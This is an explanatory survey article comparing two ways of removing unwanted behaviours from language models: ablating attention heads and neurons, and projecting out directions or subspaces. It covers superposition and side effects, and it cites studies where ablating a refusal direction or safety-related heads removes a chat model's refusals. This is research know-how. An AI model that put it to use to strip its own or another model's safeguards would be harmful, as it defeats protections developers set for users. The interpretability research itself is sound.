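# Removing Unwanted Behaviors from Language Models: Ablating Whole Components versus Editing Subspaces

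## What can be removed from a language model, and at what grain?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behavior, wanted or not, comes from one large set of learned numbers, its weights. Developers usually change that behavior by training the model further. Another approach, which grew out of research on how these networks work internally, is to find the part of the computation that produces the behavior and remove that part. It can be a component of the architecture, such as an attention head or a neuron, which the researcher switches off entirely. It can also be a direction in the model's internal activity, a pattern spread over many neurons, which the researcher subtracts while leaving the components in place. Heads and neurons often serve several functions, so switching one off may remove more than the unwanted behavior.

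Which behaviors are unwanted depends on who is deploying the model. Toxic text is the most obvious case. Reliance on a spurious cue is harder to see because the output may well be right. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb blanked out. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly choose "lock" here but still get many other sentences right, so the intervention should remove the influence of the nearest noun rather than any particular output. Unwanted knowledge can be private, dangerous or outdated, and testing for it takes many questions because the same fact can appear in the answer to any of them.

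The best-studied test case is refusal, the trained tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests. Researchers use it mostly for practical reasons: nearly every chat model refuses, refusals are easy to recognize, and it is easy to write pairs of requests in which only one triggers a refusal, which gives a clean contrast between two internal states. Toxicity, by comparison, needs a graded judgment, and a fact can be only partly removed. Developers usually want to keep refusal, but removing it still tests whether an intervention is selective. If an intervention removes refusal and leaves grammar, arithmetic and knowledge as they were, the same kind of intervention might do as well on an unwanted behavior, although refusal could be simpler inside the model than toxicity or a stored fact.

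### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that later work on ablation has largely adopted. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers follows, and every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back on. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After layer L it equals

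h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

where h_0 is the embedding and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors that the two halves of layer k add. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step.) Once a vector is in the sum it stays there, unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

The attention half of a layer consists of heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another and works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. The heads' outputs add up, so a researcher can delete one head's output without changing those of the other heads in that layer. The deletion does change the input to the layer's MLP half and to every later layer, because they read the stream after the heads have added to it.

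The MLP (multilayer perceptron) half processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. A neuron with activation a adds the vector a·w to the stream, where w is fixed by the weights, so the activation only scales w. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

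A component is any part that the architecture defines, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer. Components differ greatly in size, so the number in a model depends on which kind is counted. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks per model, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, across five models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

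### Directions and subspaces

A direction is a unit vector v in activation space, and the dot product v·h measures how much of an activation h lies along it. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Afterwards, v·h′ is zero, and the activation's value along any direction perpendicular to v is unchanged. A subspace is the set of all combinations of one or more directions. Removing one means subtracting the activation's projection onto each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

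Ablating an attention head removes everything that head writes to the residual stream, along all of its 64 or 128 dimensions, but leaves what other components write along the same dimensions. Directional ablation instead removes the residual stream's coordinate along one direction, no matter which components contributed to it.

One reason to expect a behavior to lie along a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Adding a direction to a model's activations often shifts its behavior as expected, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures. Refusal is a common example of evidence for the hypothesis, because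 Arditi and colleagues (2024) found one direction in the residual stream that steers models toward or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

Researchers who don't know in advance which direction to look for can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents each of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE feature, and clamping a feature means fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model runs.

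### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input or serves several unrelated functions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small one-layer language model and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Zeroing this neuron to suppress Korean would also interfere with the model's handling of citations.

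Most neurons appear to be polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The explanations captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them. Some of the others may have a single meaning that is hard to describe briefly, so the count doesn't measure polysemanticity exactly, but it strongly suggests that most neurons don't stand for one simple thing. Attention heads can also be polysemantic. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a head in a four-layer transformer that serves different functions in different contexts.

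One explanation is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, so each feature interferes slightly with the readout of others, but this interference stays small as long as the features rarely occur together.

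Polysemanticity and superposition often occur together, but they are different properties, and the difference affects what an intervention can achieve. If two features have perpendicular directions that sit at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the feature directions don't overlap. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. In this example, zeroing either neuron damages both features, while subtracting one feature's direction removes only that feature. Under superposition, feature directions overlap, so subtracting one also affects its neighbors.

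Training can also produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. The model's average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. Researchers have not settled how much of the polysemanticity in full-size language models comes from superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

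### What replaces the missing part

Later layers take a value from every component as input, so a researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random, and an interchange intervention uses its output on another input that the researcher chooses.

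An attention head's output consists of an average part and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation would therefore have no effect on a head that added the same constant vector to every text. Zeroing that head could still harm the model, because the later layers were trained with the constant in place.

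*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablating a component into deletion, the loss of the information it carried, and spoofing, the effect of misleading information in the substitute value. Spoofing can make later layers respond as if the input were different, or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson replaced components with the constant that did the least damage, testing GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median head or MLP block, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage from zero ablation came from the substituted zero rather than the lost information.

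The choice of substitute value does not always matter so much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for both zeros and means on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The score dropped by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a difference within the spread between runs. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Accuracy is a less sensitive measure than the one Li and Janson used, and heads picked for a large effect have more real information to lose, which may explain why the substitute value mattered less here. Still, when a study reports heavy side effects from zeroing a component, some of them may come from the substitute value rather than from the loss of the component's other functions.

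All of these interventions can be applied while the model runs, and the original model is restored as soon as they stop. A permanent edit changes the weights instead. Some ablations have the same effect either way. For example, setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero is equivalent to zeroing its activation on every run. Other edits optimize the weights toward a new behavior. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, rates these as stronger and more persistent than run-time interventions, and many include an explicit term that protects unrelated behavior. They also need full access to weights and gradients, and far more computation. Run-time interventions are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and more prone to side effects when the target is polysemantic or entangled with other behavior.

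### Efficacy, selectivity and completeness

Efficacy is how far an intervention reduces the target behavior. A common way to express it is the fraction of the behavior lost,

1 − (score with the intervention) / (score without it).

If a model gives toxic continuations to 20% of prompts before an ablation and to 8% after, the efficacy is 0.6. Kadem and Zheng review a result in which suppressing 32 heads cut toxic output by 34 to 51% across benchmarks, much more than suppressing random heads did. This efficacy figure alone doesn't show what else those 32 heads were doing.

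Selectivity is how little an intervention changes anything other than the target behavior. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it by dividing the size of the effect on the target by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviors. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of controls. For example, an ablation that ruins a model's Korean will look perfectly selective if every control is in English.

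An intervention is complete if the behavior is gone and cannot return by another route inside the model. High efficacy does not guarantee completeness, since some heads become active only when others are ablated. Canby and colleagues define completeness more narrowly, by whether a separately trained classifier can still detect the targeted property in the model's activations. In their experiments on BERT, an older language model, every method they tried traded some completeness for selectivity or the reverse. They also point out that an intervention that does nothing scores perfectly on selectivity.

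A fair comparison has to match two methods on efficacy before comparing their damage. Suppose one method removes 30% of toxic output and lowers general accuracy by one point, while another removes 90% and lowers it by four. The first does less damage, but that may be only because it was applied more weakly. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested steering methods, which shift a model's activations to bring out a chosen concept, on two Gemma 2 models. Among methods with an adjustable strength, a composite of eleven side effects generally grew as efficacy rose. Most interventions have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of heads, the number of dimensions, or the value of a clamp. A researcher can adjust it until both methods remove the same share of the behavior, then compare the damage. If one method never removes more than 50%, the two can be compared only up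 to that level.

Researchers can also hold damage equal and compare efficacy. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests a method that adds a direction to the activations, comparing it with control directions at 109 settings. The method shifted the target behavior by 0.124 on average. The controls had almost no effect on that behavior, whether they matched the method's direction in size or in how much they disturbed unrelated prompts, so general disruption cannot account for the shift.

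## Why might deleting a whole component remove more than intended?

Zeroing a neuron removes the part of each feature that lies along that neuron's axis. An example with two neurons is enough to calculate how much each feature loses.

### Two neurons and two features

An example layer has two neurons, so its activity is a pair of numbers, which may be negative. Feature A, which is unwanted, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). Feature B, which should stay, has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Both directions have length 1, and they are orthogonal because their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

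Zeroing neuron 2 turns A into (0.6, 0), which has a squared length of 0.36, so 36% of A remains. B becomes (0.8, 0), which has a squared length of 0.64, so B loses 36%. Squared length is a convenient measure because it equals the value a later layer gets when it reads along the feature's original direction. For A, that value is (0.6, 0)·(0.6, 0.8) = 0.36.

The ablation also creates interference. An input that contains only A gives a reading of zero along B when the layer is intact, but 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 when neuron 2 is off. A later layer would then respond as if about half a unit of B were present.

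Zeroing neuron 1 instead is worse, since it removes less of A (36%) and more of B (64%). Zeroing both neurons removes A and B entirely, so no choice of neurons removes A and keeps B.

Directional ablation subtracts each activation's projection onto A. This reduces A to zero and leaves B unchanged, because B has no component along A. Zeroing one neuron also removes a single dimension, so directional ablation does better only because the researcher can choose which dimension to remove.

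It is hard to say how many real neurons sit at an angle like this, and counts of polysemantic neurons may overstate the number. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that a neuron that fires for both a river bank and a financial bank may just be detecting the word "bank". In nine models, sentences that used the same word in different senses activated more neurons in common than sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. Among neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the activating input pairs shared a word form, though the test used only words with several meanings. A neuron that detects a word form could be aligned with that single feature. Zeroing the neuron would affect both senses of the word, but so would projecting out the feature.

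### A third feature

Now add a feature C with the direction (1, 0). Three features share two dimensions, which is superposition, and projecting out A is no longer free. The dot product of C and A is 0.6, so the projection leaves

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48),

which has a squared length of 0.64. C has lost 36%.

In general, removing a unit direction v from a feature with unit direction f reduces the feature's squared length by a fraction (v·f)², which is the squared cosine of the angle between them. This follows from the Pythagorean theorem. A feature orthogonal to v is unchanged, while one at 45 degrees to v loses half its squared length.

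| Share of squared length lost | A (unwanted) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero neuron 1 | 36% | 64% | 100% |
| Zero neuron 2 | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Project out A | 100% | 0% | 36% |

Zeroing neuron 2 doesn't harm C, because C lies entirely on neuron 1. It also removes less of A than subtracting the full projection onto A does, so a fair comparison has to weaken the projection until both remove the same amount. Subtracting 40% of the projection leaves A with 0.6 of its length, or 36% of its squared length, as zeroing neuron 2 does. At that strength, the projection removes 23% of C's squared length and none of B's, while zeroing neuron 2 removes 36% of B's and none of C's. The projection does less damage in total, but to a different feature, so a researcher who tested only C would conclude that the neuron was the better target.

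### How much does a typical feature lose?

Removing a subspace spanned by k perpendicular directions reduces a feature's squared length by a fraction equal to the sum of its squared cosines with those directions. For a feature with a random direction in a d-dimensional space, this fraction averages k/d, because the squared cosines with a full set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1 and, since all directions are equally likely, each averages 1/d. Removing one direction from a 4,096-dimensional space therefore reduces a random feature's squared length by 1/4,096 on average, or about 0.02%.

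The same estimate holds for zeroing k of a layer's d neurons. Zeroing neurons removes more unrelated information than projecting out directions, mainly because it takes more neurons to remove a feature. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over 400 of a layer's 16,384 neurons. Removing 90% of it means zeroing 360 neurons, which also removes 2.2% of a random direction. Projecting out the feature's own direction removes all of the feature and only 0.006% of a random direction.

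Subspace methods can also remove more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) compares the erasure method it introduces, also called LEACE, with an older one that repeatedly trains a classifier to detect a concept and projects out the directions the classifier uses. To erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The older method removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still partly detect parts of speech afterward. By the k/d estimate, a random feature would lose 2% under LEACE and 47% under the older method.

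*LEACE* also offers a check of the estimate on larger models. It erased parts of speech at the input of every layer and, as a control, erased random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The random erasures left the prediction loss of LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters unchanged to two decimals, but raised the loss of the smallest model, Pythia 160M, from 0.90 to 0.99 bits per byte. This is expected, because 17 dimensions are 0.4% of the 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 2.2% of the 768 in Pythia 160M. Erasing parts of speech in LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, so removing even a few dimensions can greatly increase the loss if the model relies on them.

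A network could in principle arrange its features to overlap less than random directions do, but only slightly less. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on this overlap. For n unit directions in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs add up to at least n(n − d)/d. When n is much larger than d, this bound averages nearly 1/d per pair, about the same as for random directions.

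The individual losses are tiny, but they add up. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, removing one feature's direction takes, on average, a combined squared length of at least 9 from the other 40,959, equivalent to nine whole features. In small spaces the loss is more concentrated. In the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which has five features in two dimensions, removing one feature's direction takes about 10% of the squared length of each of the two nearest features and 65% of each of the two farthest. The farthest lose most because they point almost the opposite way, and the loss depends on the squared cosine of the angle, which ignores sign.

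These figures measure geometry, and the effect on behavior may be larger or smaller. As Shi and colleagues note, a bound on overlap doesn't directly bound the loss on a task. A small error may have no effect on a later layer, or it may push a reading below the threshold at which that layer responds.

### Why do related features lose more?

The features closest in meaning to the unwanted one are often those a researcher most wants to keep, and their directions are not random. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of words that occur together in Wikipedia passages, storing 10,000 words in far fewer dimensions. Under strong compression, the word directions clustered by meaning, and the months formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they occur with.

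"December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, so some overlap between their features usually makes the network's reading of either word more accurate. Clusters of such related words weakened when the network had more dimensions and returned when training penalized large weights, as is standard for language models. If two related features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing one direction also removes 25% of the other's squared length, about a thousand times the amount expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

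*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) measured this kind of loss in Llama models. The unwanted concept was gender stereotype, such as the expectation that a plumber is a man, and the related concept to keep was factual gender, which distinguishes "waiter" from "waitress". In the unmodified Llama 3 8B, one unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 4.0, and one unit of factual score multiplied them by 19.0. A multiplier of 1 would mean no influence.

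Three erasure methods applied to the last layer all brought the stereotype multiplier down to between 0.8 and 0.9, so they were about equally effective. The factual multiplier fell to 3.5 with an ordinary perpendicular projection, 7.7 with LEACE and 13.4 with SPLICE, which Holsteg and colleagues designed to protect a chosen related concept.

SPLICE and LEACE both use an oblique projection. It still subtracts a multiple of the unwanted direction v, but it uses a different vector u to decide how much:

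h′ = h − (u·h)v, where u·v = 1.

Any u that satisfies u·v = 1 sends v to zero, so the researcher can choose among them. LEACE uses the u that changes the activations least on average, and SPLICE also requires the edit to preserve the chosen concept.

In the two-neuron example, u = (0, 1.25) removes A completely and leaves C unchanged. But it turns B into (1.25, 0), which is longer than before and points in C's direction. With only two dimensions, an edit that removes A can't preserve both B and C. With thousands of dimensions, a researcher can protect many chosen neighbors, as long as the unwanted direction isn't a combination of theirs. However, unprotected features may change more. Even the protected concept can change in practice. In Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual multiplier from 15.7 to 24.3. Holsteg and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

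Another weakness of the squared cosine as a measure of damage is that it depends on the scale of each coordinate. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows more generally that the overlap between features depends on how one measures lengths and angles. Suppose someone rescales the example network so that neuron 2's activation doubles and the weights that read it halve. The network still computes exactly what it did before, but A is now (0.6, 1.6) and B is (0.8, −1.2). By the squared cosine, projecting out A now removes 34% of B instead of none, and 12% of C instead of 36%. Scale matters for stored facts too, since Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, found the overlap between facts only after rescaling the activations to equalize their variance. Cosines can suggest which features are at risk, but finding out what the model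 has lost requires testing its behavior.

### One component or one direction?

In the two-neuron example, both interventions act on the same layer. In the residual stream they differ in kind, because every component adds a vector to it. Take three components and three perpendicular directions, and let each cell of a table give how much one component writes along one direction:

| | Unwanted direction | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
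|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Head 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| MLP block | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual stream | 6 | 5 | 7 |

Ablating head 1 deletes a row and leaves the stream at (3, 4, 5). Half of the unwanted direction remains, while direction 2 loses a fifth and direction 3 loses two sevenths. Directional ablation deletes a column and leaves (0, 5, 7). A researcher can also delete a single cell by projecting the unwanted direction out of head 1's output only. This leaves (3, 5, 7), which removes as much of the unwanted direction as ablating the whole head, without reducing directions 2 and 3.

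Deleting the whole column is not always the best choice. Under superposition, head 2 and the MLP block may write along the unwanted direction because another feature overlaps with it. If only head 1 contributes to the unwanted behavior, deleting just its cell preserves what the other two write, but if all three contribute, deleting just that cell leaves half of the behavior's signal in place.

In a real model, unlike in the table, either intervention also changes what later layers write. Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough, since a later component can write along it again. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) therefore describes a version that applies the projection at every layer and token position. Projecting a sum gives the same result as projecting each term and then adding them, so this version removes what the original embedding and every component write along that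 direction.

Deleting a component has the same effect as removing an unwanted direction only if the component writes along that direction and no other, and nothing else writes along it. A single neuron meets the first condition if its output vector points along the unwanted direction. The second condition almost never holds, because a model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so most neurons' output vectors must overlap with others. Attention heads also fail the first condition, since each can write along many dimensions.

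Zeroing a neuron is the same as projecting its axis out of the layer's activations. If the unwanted feature lies exactly on that axis, ablating the neuron and projecting out the feature are the same intervention.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Directional ablation sets the activation's coordinate along v to zero, which treats zero as the value that means "feature absent". Suppose the coordinate is around 10 on inputs that trigger the behavior and around 6 on all others. Zero would then be a value that later layers have hardly ever received, as far below normal as the behavior is above it, and more. A neutral replacement would be 6. The formula for that adds a constant m:

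h′ = h − (v·h)v + m·v.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that plain directional ablation uses projection to remove the information along a direction, but doesn't guarantee that the model can use the resulting activation. In one model, this ablation produced nonsense output.

Setting even a few individual coordinates to zero can be harmful. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that LLaMA2-7B has up to four activations far larger than the rest, reaching about 2,600 when the median is 0.2. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and hardly vary with the input.

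Setting these four numbers to zero at a single layer raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations also had no effect. At those tokens, the activation lies almost entirely along two of its 4,096 coordinates, so zeroing them removes far more of it than the negligible share that the k/d estimate gives for a random direction.

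The damage from zeroing varies by model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to more than 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, and left it at 10.99 in OPT-6.7B. Setting the activations to their averages did almost no harm in nearly every model. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would damage, so a researcher cannot assume it is safe in one model because it was safe in another.

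By design, LEACE removes only an activation's deviation from the mean. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain directional erasure is a special case of LEACE, for activations whose mean is zero and whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under those conditions, plain directional erasure is also the smallest change that achieves the erasure. Real activations are often far from meeting these conditions, as massive activations show.

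The part-of-speech experiment suggests how much damage this can do. The perpendicular projection tested there doesn't correct for the mean and ignores correlations between coordinates. It raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for LEACE, although both remove everything a linear classifier could use to detect the part of speech. That is worse than the 2.90 a predictor would score using only token frequencies. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the mean from that of the correlations.

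An average can also be a poor choice. In the example above, if half of the reference inputs trigger the behavior, the mean is 8, so later layers would receive a half-triggered value on every input. Averaging only over inputs without the behavior gives 6 and avoids this problem, but it requires a good set of such inputs. Another option is Li and Janson's constant, which is fitted to do the least damage, since their definition covers directions as well as heads and neurons.

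Comparing component ablation with direction ablation is cleaner if both replace what they remove with the same kind of value, or if each uses the replacement value that does the least harm.

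## What is lost when attention heads and neurons are ablated?

Ablating some attention heads harms several kinds of behavior at once, while ablating others removes one skill and leaves the rest of the model almost unchanged. The results also depend on how researchers choose the heads, what they test afterward and, in one case, where in the code they set values to zero.

### Successor heads

A successor head is an attention head that promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied one closely, in Pythia-1.4B, by ablating it on 128 passages of ordinary text and sorting the positions where the model's prediction of the next token got worse. They identified four kinds of behavior:

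- Succession: the correct token directly follows one that the head attends to, as "15" follows "14".
- Acronyms: the correct token is an acronym whose last letter begins the word that the head attends to most, such as "OSD" and "Defense".
- Greater-than: the correct token comes later in the same sequence but not directly after, as "third" does after "first".
- Copying: the correct token has already appeared in the passage, and the head attends to it.

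The table gives each behavior's share of the added loss, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

| Ablation | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect, mean | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Total effect, resample | 30% | 6.5% | 11% | 6.2% |
| Direct effect, resample | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect effect, mean | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |

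The total effect of deleting a head is the resulting change in the model's output. The direct effect includes only what the head itself adds to the final output, and the indirect effect includes only what it changes through later components.

Under mean ablation, succession accounts for 27% of the total effect, and the other three behaviors together account for almost exactly the same share. The remaining 46% or so comes from positions that fit none of the four descriptions. Deleting this head to stop the model from continuing sequences would therefore mostly damage other predictions. The shares partly reflect how common each behavior is in ordinary text, so they don't show that ablation harms an individual acronym prediction less than a numbered-list prediction. The head certainly matters for succession, its main function. In all 64 numbered lists that Gould and colleagues collected, it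 made a larger direct contribution to the correct next item than any other head did.

Superposition doesn't obviously explain this combination of functions. It causes the least interference when features rarely occur together, but succession and acronyms can compete in the same sentence. After "the First Limited Corporation", for example, the text could continue with either "Second" or "FLC".

### Behaviors that depend on several heads

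Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screened all 384 heads of Pythia-410M for attention to the token that followed the earlier A. Eleven heads gave that token at least 50 times the attention it would get if they attended to every position equally.

The intact model got only 3.7% of 2,000 test sequences right because the sequences consisted of random tokens. Ablating three of the heads lowered this to 0.85%, ablating eight lowered it to 0.10%, and ablating all eleven lowered it to zero. The last three heads accounted for only two correct answers, but the experiment shows that ablating only one "induction head" would have left part of the behavior in place. Each additional head ablated could also remove other behaviors.

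At least one of the eleven heads has a second role. It attends mainly to the first token of the text, at 287 times the uniform level, but also to the induction target, at 124 times the uniform level. Ablating this head alone halved induction accuracy. Xu reports that such heads are common in larger models. The attention figures measure where the heads attend, but not what the model loses when their attention to the first token is removed.

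A head with a single role can also be necessary for several behaviors. In Pythia 1B, Xu ablated eight heads that attend mainly to the preceding token, and induction accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, although none of the eight was an induction head. Induction heads use the output of these earlier heads to find the right position. Because the damage comes from this dependence rather than from polysemanticity, a finer intervention would not necessarily avoid it. Removing the direction that carries the preceding-token information should also break induction.

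### Heads that can be deleted with little other damage

The clearest case of selective head ablation comes from a small model that Xu trained on children's stories. Some training passages stated a secret code that the model later had to recall. Ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy on this task from 84% to 15%, while the loss on ordinary stories rose from 1.706 to 1.823. Ablating four other heads in the same layer raised the loss almost as much, to 1.802, but left accuracy at 85%, so most of the side damage was not specific to the heads that mattered for the task. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised the loss to 3.963 and reduced accuracy to 13%, only slightly lower than ablating the first set of four did.

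The code task was artificial and made up a tenth of the training examples, which may have encouraged heads to specialize. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern for more natural skills (math, coding, rhyming and swearing) in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Of these, swearing is one a developer might well want to remove. Zeroing as few as five heads lowered performance on the target skill by up to 60%. Zeroing the five heads most important for math, for example, did relatively little harm to other tasks. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, likewise report that ablating a few safety-related heads had little effect on helpfulness.

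These results are strong evidence that deleting a head doesn't always do broad damage. They are weaker evidence about typical heads, because the researchers searched for heads with a large effect on one skill. The same search also found what *Compressed Sensing* calls universal heads, whose removal severely harms many skills at once. Even where the side damage is small, the head may have had other functions that later layers compensated for.

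### A stress test for claims about heads

Researchers often describe a head by the task that suffers when they ablate it, as in "arithmetic head". Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested such descriptions in three chat models with seven to eight billion parameters. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times and factual recall. For each head h, the selectivity score was

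s_h = (damage to the target task) − (largest damage to any other task).

Damage here means the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

Quirke picked the five best heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and task and zeroed them together. By Quirke's classification, 13 of the sets were cleanly selective, two damaged the target but also had broader effects, and three failed. Five of the 18 show how much the results varied:

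| Model and task | Target damage | Largest other damage | Selectivity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1.875 | 0.486 | 1.389 | clean |
| Llama, comparisons | 0.611 | 0.098 | 0.513 | clean |
| Llama, dates | 1.206 | 0.721 | 0.485 | clean |
| Mistral, digits | 0.543 | 0.240 | 0.303 | broad |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 0.951 | 0.953 | −0.002 | not selective |

The score subtracts the largest damage to any other task, which is stricter than subtracting the average because an average could hide serious harm to one task when several others were unaffected. But the score can still be high when the side damage is large. The Llama sets for comparisons and dates have nearly the same score, yet the largest side damage is 16% of the target damage for comparisons and 60% for dates. This ratio is below 17% in ten of the 13 clean sets, which supports the case for selective heads, although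 Quirke chose the heads for their high selectivity.

The Mistral arithmetic result came mostly from one head in the first layer. Ablating that head alone caused 0.877 nats of damage to arithmetic and almost exactly as much to another task, so someone who tested only arithmetic could easily have concluded that the head was specific to arithmetic.

The "clean" verdict didn't always hold up under further testing either. In Qwen, one head caused most of the arithmetic damage, and the five-head set looked selective, at 0.364 nats against 0.051. But when Quirke had the model generate answers to a larger set of problems, the ablation lowered exact accuracy by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on control prompts, mostly on clock times. The head mattered while the model was producing the answer, not while it was reading the question. Quirke concludes that the head supports the expected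 answer in general, not only in arithmetic.

The rest of the stress test examines what a head contributes, beyond whether it matters. A classifier could often identify the type of task from the selected heads' activations, and restoring a head's original activation on the same prompt often repaired most of the damage. Quirke then copied activations between prompts for different operations. If a head carried the instruction "add", copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

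In Qwen's clock-time prompts, copying the activation from a prompt that asked for a different operation than the target raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. Copying it from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the activation had carried over general context and not the operation. No head in the study passed all four tests, which covered about eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The results still support the weaker claims that many of the heads matter for the task, and that some matter mainly while the model processes the prompt and others mainly while it produces the answer.

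Transfer may fail even when the relevant information is present, so a failure doesn't prove that a head lacks the operation. In Qwen, a state that supplied a missing instruction raised success from 27% to 80%, but the same state could not override an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Still, a label such as "arithmetic head" is weak evidence about what else will break if a developer deletes the head.

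### Neurons that distinguish word senses

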